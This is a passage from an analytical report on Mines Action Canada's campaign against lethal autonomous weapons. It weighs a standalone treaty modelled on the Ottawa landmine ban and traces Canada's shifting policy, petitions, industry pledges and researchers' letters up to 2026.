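Hannon's conclusion depends first on his claim about the veto. States can reach agreement despite it, as the laser ban shows, but talks fail when a powerful state wants to keep the option of using a weapon. That happened with landmines in 1996 and with cluster munitions a decade later. Russia and the United States both have large military AI programmes, so there is little reason to expect a different result by 2028.

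A treaty made elsewhere also depends on a willing majority being able to negotiate alone, and there are good precedents for this. Only 50 states took full part in the October 1996 conference where Axworthy issued his challenge, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), and 122 signed the Ottawa Treaty 14 months later. The 98 states that backed a binding instrument in 2026 would be a larger starting group.

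Some of the states calling for negotiations might not join talks outside the CCW, however. Several have declared a military interest in autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots. These governments may be comfortable in the CCW because they would have a veto there, and more cautious about a conference that could outvote them.

Finally, the treaty would need to influence countries that refused to join. Hannon said in 2019 that the cluster munitions treaty had done this, because manufacturers and banks in countries outside it had dropped the weapon to protect their reputations. Global Rift similarly claims that the United States, China and Russia never joined the Ottawa Treaty on landmines, yet for years the main holdouts largely avoided using mines. They may have had little need for them then. Russia has since used them extensively in Ukraine, according to the Ukrainian foreign ministry.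 Stigma probably affects companies and democracies more than a government fighting a major war, and autonomy would be harder to stigmatize. A bank can refuse to lend to a company that makes cluster bombs, but the cameras, chips and software in an autonomous drone come from companies with many other customers.

Speed is the most obvious argument for negotiating a treaty outside the CCW. The Ottawa Process took 14 months, while CCW members have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years. They have spent little of that time meeting. In 2026 the expert group had two five-day sessions, and the annual meeting that scheduled them lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will.

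But the comparison is too favorable to the Ottawa Process. By October 1996, campaigners had been working for a landmine ban for several years, and the CCW had already spent months on the subject. Everyone knew what a mine was and what it did to people. The years of talks in Geneva have also produced a draft on human control, which a standalone conference could start from, as the landmine negotiators did with Austria's text.

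### Would it work without the military powers?

A standalone treaty would almost certainly begin without Russia and the United States, so it would not restrain two of the countries most able to build the weapons. Supporters can reply that the CCW is not restraining them either. For the foreseeable future, the alternative to a treaty without these states is no treaty. A partial treaty would at least bind its members' armies and could discourage their companies from supplying others.

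That reply is convincing for a country with no dangerous neighbours, but less so for one that expects to fight a state outside the treaty. This weakness has mattered for the Ottawa Treaty, which Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, have left. Poland's withdrawal was the last to take effect, on 20 February 2026. Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty during the war, but Canada, the UN and legal experts say it cannot do that. *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), from the British mine-clearance charity MAG, calls the five withdrawals "an unprecedented setback".

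In a joint statement in December 2025, delivered by Mine Action Review and published by Norwegian People's Aid (2025), Mines Action Canada and its partners called the treaty "a remarkable success". Members and other states have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, according to Global Rift, and 32 members have cleared every minefield they knew of. The treaty still has 162 members, and Tonga and Lebanon joined recently. The departure of five countries after a quarter of a century seems a weak reason to call it a failure.

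The withdrawals are also a poor argument for staying in the CCW, since states can leave that convention and its protocols too. They show that governments may abandon any arms treaty when they feel threatened enough. A treaty on autonomous weapons might face withdrawals sooner, because drones matter more to modern armies than mines do. Deen reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has said drones caused most of the casualties in Ukraine in one year. People still fly most of these drones, but jamming gives both sides a reason to automate the final attack.

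The coalition's two-tier proposal may be easier to keep than the landmine ban in one respect, because a threatened country could still use autonomous weapons against tanks, aircraft and missiles. It would have to give up those that target soldiers. It is unclear how many governments near Russia would accept this limit, and that may be the hardest question a standalone negotiation would face.

Cheating would also be difficult to detect, because autonomy can depend on software alone and the wreckage may not show whether a person chose the target. The Ottawa Treaty works without a permanent inspectorate because members report on their own stocks and the researchers of the *Landmine Monitor* check what they can. A treaty on autonomy could copy this, and the Geneva draft already calls for systems whose actions people can trace afterwards. But the armies concerned would hold the records, so outsiders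 would depend on leaks, captured weapons and patterns of attack. A treaty could still influence what most members buy and how they train, but it would give a nervous government little assurance that its neighbour was complying.

Campaigners also disagree with some diplomats about timing. Rauf expects an alternative process to depend on whether the CCW achieves anything in 2027 and 2028. If states wait, hesitant governments would lose the excuse that nobody had given the CCW a fair chance, but armies would have two more years to buy the weapons and build their plans around them. States can avoid this choice by negotiating outside the CCW while its talks continue, as they did over cluster munitions.

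A government would have to invite others to negotiate, as Canada did for landmines in 1996 and Norway did for cluster munitions in 2007. Austria, one of the seven states that proposed negotiations in 2026, is a plausible candidate.

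## How has it tried to change policy in Canada, and with what result?

Since 2013 Mines Action Canada has asked the Canadian government to outlaw autonomous weapons in Canada and support an international ban, but it has achieved neither. It came closest in December 2019, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau told his foreign minister to work for a ban, but Canada's diplomats did not follow through. The defence department now says that a person must take part in any use of lethal force. Because this is a policy rather than a law, a later government could drop it.

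### Petitions and public events

Mines Action Canada began its efforts to change Canadian policy on 9 July 2013 with an online petition, which it called the first action in Canada in support of the new campaign. The petition asked the government to immediately ban developing or deploying killer robots in Canada and to support a pre-emptive global ban. Hannon said that other countries were developing policies while "Canada has thus far been silent".

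Mines Action Canada's petition page, *Keep Killer Robots Fiction*, shows only 413 signatures against a goal of 1,000, the latest from February 2023. Yet 60 percent of Canadians opposed autonomous weapons in an Ipsos poll in December 2018, up from 55 percent in January 2017, according to OpenCanada. Most Canadians apparently oppose the weapons when a pollster asks but do not care enough to act, and a government can safely ignore such opposition.

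The organisation held its Canadian launch in Ottawa in April 2014, two weeks before the first CCW meeting on killer robots. Ottawa law professor Ian Kerr and Peter Asaro of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control supported it. Asaro noted that the United States already had a policy on the weapons and said Canada and other countries needed one too. Hannon appealed to Canada's record on landmines. Mines Action Canada called the week's events the first steps towards "a national conversation".

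The public discussion remained limited. In late 2015 the organisation ran a video contest for young people, which a student at Florida State University won. Probably in early 2018, Hannon spoke to the Halifax branch of the Canadian International Council, a foreign-policy society, and Hunt joined a public panel on the AI arms race, according to Mines Action Canada. In a blog post accompanying the talk, Hannon wrote that stopping the weapons would take "a lot of political will".

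Mines Action Canada announced a petition to Parliament on 10 March 2023. That October Elizabeth May, the Green member for Saanich—Gulf Islands in British Columbia, presented a petition to the House of Commons and credited it to the "Stop Killer Robots" campaign. May did not name Mines Action Canada, but it was probably the same petition, since some of the organisation's staff live in Victoria, next to her constituency. The petitioners wanted Canada to prohibit the development, import and use of autonomous weapons, and to lead work on international rules through the UN General Assembly (House of Commons, 2023).

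May did not say how many people had signed the petition. The House accepts paper petitions with only 25 signatures and electronic ones with 500, so presenting one is weak evidence of public support. Members had submitted written questions about military robots in January 2014, according to openparliament.ca, and about autonomous weapons in June 2018, but May said she did not think the subject had come up in the House before. She cared about the issue and still had not noticed these questions, which suggests that Parliament had paid it little attention.

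### Companies and researchers

The best-known Canadian statements against autonomous weapons came from people who build robots and AI. Mines Action Canada publicised these statements but did not write them.

On 13 August 2014, Clearpath Robotics, a company in Kitchener, Ontario, promised to "not manufacture weaponized robots that remove humans from the loop". Ryan Gariepy, its co-founder and chief technology officer, wrote in an open letter that killer robots were unwise and unethical and that states should ban them. Mines Action Canada called Clearpath the first robotics company to make such a pledge. Hannon said it had "set the ethical standard" for the industry and hoped other companies would follow.

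The promise did not stop Clearpath from doing military research, which it said it would continue, and the wording would have let it build an armed robot as long as a person stayed in the loop. In October 2022 it joined Boston Dynamics and four other robotics companies in a broader pledge not to weaponise their general-purpose robots. The American company Rockwell Automation bought Clearpath a year later, and it is unclear whether the new owner considers itself bound by either pledge.

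Gariepy's letter endorsed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, so the coalition had presumably influenced him. But Mines Action Canada probably did not arrange the pledge, since it would have said so in its release, which only "welcomes" the decision.

The researchers' letter of 2 November 2017 had more political weight. *An Open Letter to the Prime Minister of Canada* urged Trudeau to take a leading position against autonomous weapons. Kerr wrote it with four of the country's most prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Rich Sutton and Doina Precup. More than 200 others in the Canadian research community signed it.

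According to Mines Action Canada, they asked Canada to become the 20th country to support a ban, to announce this at the CCW meeting later that month, and to work with other states on a new agreement. They also wanted a national law, according to Hunt's OpenCanada article. The government had reason to listen because it had just put $125 million into a national AI strategy that promised leadership on AI ethics, and the letter's co-authors included leaders of the three research centres taking part.

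But Trudeau did not answer quickly. In June 2018, seven months later, a member of Parliament asked in writing when he would respond and whether the government was working on a policy "beyond a single sentence" in its defence review (House of Commons, 2018).

Mines Action Canada welcomed this letter too, in a release the week before the CCW meeting. Some states had said in earlier talks that a ban could hold back AI research in general. Hunt replied in the release that the letter, and a similar one from Australia, showed "those concerns are misplaced", because the researchers themselves were asking for a ban. The letters are good evidence that many leading researchers did not feel threatened, but weaker evidence that a ban would not harm AI research, since researchers who expected to lose military funding had no reason to sign.

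Hunt also argued that the weapons were the greater danger to civilian AI, because they would destroy public trust in it. Mines Action Canada had made this case to CCW delegates in a 2015 memo on robotics. In 2019 Hunt supported the argument with a survey in which only 39 percent of Canadians trusted AI to contribute positively to the economy, and 25 percent trusted AI companies to do what was right for the country. But trust was already this low before anyone had seen autonomous weapons on the news, so other worries must account for most of the distrust. People also use satellite navigation every day without minding that it guides bombs.

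### The engineering course

Unlike the pledge and the letter, the work with engineering students is partly Mines Action Canada's own. For several years it has been a "client" in an introductory design course at the University of Ottawa, in partnership with the university's Canadian Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Ethical Design Lab. Students learn project management by solving a problem the client sets, and Mines Action Canada sets problems about the dangers of autonomous weapons.

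From January to April 2025, teams of students converted "Battle Bots" to peaceful uses and then wrote manifestos from the robot's point of view. Battle Bots are commercial toy robots that shoot pellets from a turret, and the manufacturer markets them to students. One team wrote that the more people design machines to hurt, "the more we become comfortable with harm". Hunt read from the manifestos to the expert group in Geneva that September, according to Mines Action Canada.

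Hunt told the delegates that the students unanimously opposed autonomous weapons. That is not surprising in a course whose client campaigns against them, and it is weak evidence of what engineering students in general think. The course may matter more for what the students do later, because some of them will work for companies that sell to armed forces and will at least have thought about the question.

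### From silence to a promise

Canada took part in the CCW talks from the start in 2014 but had no detailed position. Before the 2015 election, the Liberal Party promised to work with experts and civil society on "appropriate policies" for the use and spread of autonomous weapons. Mines Action Canada recalled the promise in *2016* (2016), after the party had won. The new government's 2017 defence policy contained one sentence on the subject, which committed the armed forces to "maintaining appropriate human involvement" in the use of lethal force.

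At the UN, Canadian diplomats occasionally spoke about international humanitarian law and weapons reviews. In January 2019, Hunt summarized the government's position as "nowhere special".

The change came that December, when Trudeau sent mandate letters to his ministers after another election. These public letters list what the prime minister expects each minister to do. In his letter to François-Philippe Champagne, the foreign minister, Trudeau called for him to promote an international ban on developing or using "fully autonomous weapons systems".

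Mines Action Canada called this "pretty big news", since Canada had been "waffling" for years. It thought states could agree on a ban within two to three years if Canada's diplomats had enough time, money and political support. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, was also enthusiastic in *In a welcome shift, Canada makes banning killer robots a foreign policy* (2020).

It is hard to say who deserves credit for the instruction. Mines Action Canada had asked for something like it since 2013, but the AI researchers, whose success the government wanted to advertise, had asked too.

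The instruction was also vague. Canada had no official definition of an autonomous weapon system, as the Library of Parliament (2019) noted that same month, so it was unclear which weapons Champagne was meant to ban. Project Ploughshares' *How Canada can get up to speed on the ban* advised the government to explain what it meant by "appropriate human involvement" and said the defence department and the armed forces would have to support the policy fully.

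Champagne left the foreign ministry in January 2021, a little over a year after receiving the letter. Project Ploughshares' *No Canadian leadership on autonomous weapons* later concluded that the mandate "was never implemented". In March 2022 Canada and five of its military partners, including the United States and the United Kingdom, proposed principles and good practices that appeared to be voluntary. Canada did not join the 23 countries, among them Austria, Ireland and Switzerland, that called for limits and regulations on certain weapons.

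### Canada's case for waiting

Canada voted for the General Assembly's 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons. In its submission to the UN the next year, *Canada’s views on Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, it said it opposes fully autonomous weapons, partly because they would make it hard to trace who was responsible for a decision. It holds commanders accountable for all force used under their command, whether by a soldier or a machine.

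In its submission, Canada accepted that a binding treaty is one option, but said it was unclear what gaps in existing law a treaty would fill, and therefore what it would contain. It wanted states to agree first on how much human involvement the law already requires. It would support the principle that weapons must keep "an appropriate level of human involvement", a prohibition on systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and a voluntary exchange of information about weapons reviews.

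This position is coherent, and it is reasonable to ask what a treaty would add before negotiating one. But it depends heavily on Canada's definition. Canada would call a weapon "fully autonomous" if it lacks appropriate human involvement, and says that any such weapon already breaks the law. It can therefore oppose these weapons and still see no need for a new ban. The hard cases are weapons with some human involvement, such as a drone that a soldier launches towards a village to look for fighters, because Canada left for later the question of what involvement is "appropriate".

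The submission shares Hunt's concern about bias. Canada calls bias in the design of these weapons a primary concern and says the 2023 resolution could have gone further on it. It also recalls a meeting on its feminist foreign policy at which civil society groups warned that the weapons could worsen existing biases. Hunt had made similar arguments since 2019, so Mines Action Canada may have had some influence. However, Canada did not accept that the concern about bias called for a treaty.

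Canada was not among the 42 states that said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate, or the four that joined them in November. That month the Government of Canada submitted a working paper to the CCW, *General exchange of views* (2025), which praised the expert group's "incremental progress" and stressed that existing law applies to new technology. The paper uses the campaign's phrase "meaningful human control", but limits such control to cases "where it is required" to uphold the law. Canada was more willing to consider change on incendiary weapons, and suggested that states discuss whether the current rules were still adequate.

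By March 2026 more than 70 states supported negotiations on the expert group's draft. In *Policy Brief on Canada’s Position on Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Craig Martin was still urging Canada to join them, which suggests it had not. He calls Canada's approach "studied ambiguity" and thinks it was understandable while the talks were making no progress. But the draft now closely matches what Canada says it wants on human control and humanitarian law. It also answers Canada's main objection of 2024 by showing what a treaty might contain.

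Canada's caution may have more ordinary causes. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares, told the House defence committee that Canada had "sat on the sidelines" and suggested that both the foreign and defence departments lacked resources, according to openparliament.ca. The first remark is a little severe, since Martin credits Canada with substantive papers on algorithmic bias and on how rules could build on existing law. Canada's alliance with the United States, which opposes a treaty, probably matters more than a lack of resources. Canadian forces expect to fight beside American ones, and a treaty that bound Canada but not the United States could make that harder.

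Canada can probably continue like this for some time. Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that the Geneva conference of November 2026 extended the talks for two years without a firm commitment to binding rules. A state could accept that result without deciding whether it wants a treaty.

### A rule for the armed forces

Canada has been firmer about its own military. Its defence AI strategy says that "applications involving lethal force must always retain the human in the loop", according to *For Canada, the march of the killer robots* (Reevely, 2026). A defence department spokesperson explained that a person can challenge biased data and be held accountable for the decision.

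Read literally, the Canadian rule is stricter in one way than Stop Killer Robots' current two-tier proposal. It would require a person in the loop for any lethal attack, whereas the proposal would allow some autonomous attacks on tanks. But the rule's wording does not specify how much the person must know or how long they must have to decide. Marijan told Reevely that AI can suggest more targets than people have time to assess, which is the problem Hunt described in Gaza.

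Reevely doubts that Canada can hold to the principle while the United States and China develop autonomous weapons. Daniel Araya, of the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Ontario, told him that automation was "inevitable" because AI is too fast for people to supervise in combat. Araya still wants international limits and thinks Canada should mediate talks on them. Leah West, a former Canadian officer who teaches at Carleton University, thinks the existing laws of war are adequate for holding commanders to account, but says current systems are not ready for use in areas full of civilians.

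Companies are under pressure too. Cohere, Canada's leading AI developer, has sought military business. When Reevely asked whether it would insist on contract terms to keep its tools out of autonomous weapons, a spokesperson did not answer directly. Clearpath was more willing to make a commitment in 2014, when fewer customers wanted such weapons.

### The call for a national law

On 4 June 2026 the government published *AI for All*, a national strategy on AI. According to Mines Action Canada, Hunt was glad that it focused on improving Canadians' lives rather than on defence, but thought it should have included limits on harmful uses. She called for a law against the development, production and use of autonomous weapons "as soon as possible", which was essentially what the 2013 petition had demanded.

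Hunt again based her argument mainly on public trust. The strategy reports that 36 percent of Canadians believe AI is harmful to society and that half see it as a threat to humanity. Hunt argued that military uses would make this distrust worse, and mentioned the bombing of a school in Iran that killed more than 100 children. But Reevely had reported in March that it was unclear whether AI had picked the school as a target. Software that picks targets is also not an autonomous weapon, as Hunt had written about Gaza. She wanted restrictions on target selection as well, but her proposed law would cover only autonomous weapons.

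The arguments for a national law are stronger. It would put the defence department's rule into law, so that only Parliament could change it, and it could also bind Canadian companies that sell weapons abroad. Canada could pass it without waiting for agreement in Geneva. The main drawback is that Canadian forces would give up an option that an enemy might keep, but the government says it has already given up that option. If that is true, a carefully drafted law would restrict it little further. Its reluctance to pass one suggests that it wants to be able to change its mind.

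Parliament has shown little interest. The House industry committee held the last meeting of its study on AI in strategic industries on 16 June 2026. Giuliani, a McGill University student who volunteered with Mines Action Canada, found (2026) that autonomous weapons had come up only once, in testimony from Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the 2017 letter. Bengio told the committee that ethics and competitiveness were compatible because customers want responsible AI. He recommended training models to respect legal limits, regulating autonomous weapons and cooperating with other countries on military AI.

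The committee's subject was industry, so weapons unsurprisingly received little attention. Giuliani argued that they deserved more because armed forces can adapt general-purpose models that companies develop for civilian customers. Giuliani also suggested that developers check for military uses before releasing a model. The committee planned to report after the House returned in the autumn, but one witness's answer gave it little basis for recommending a ban.
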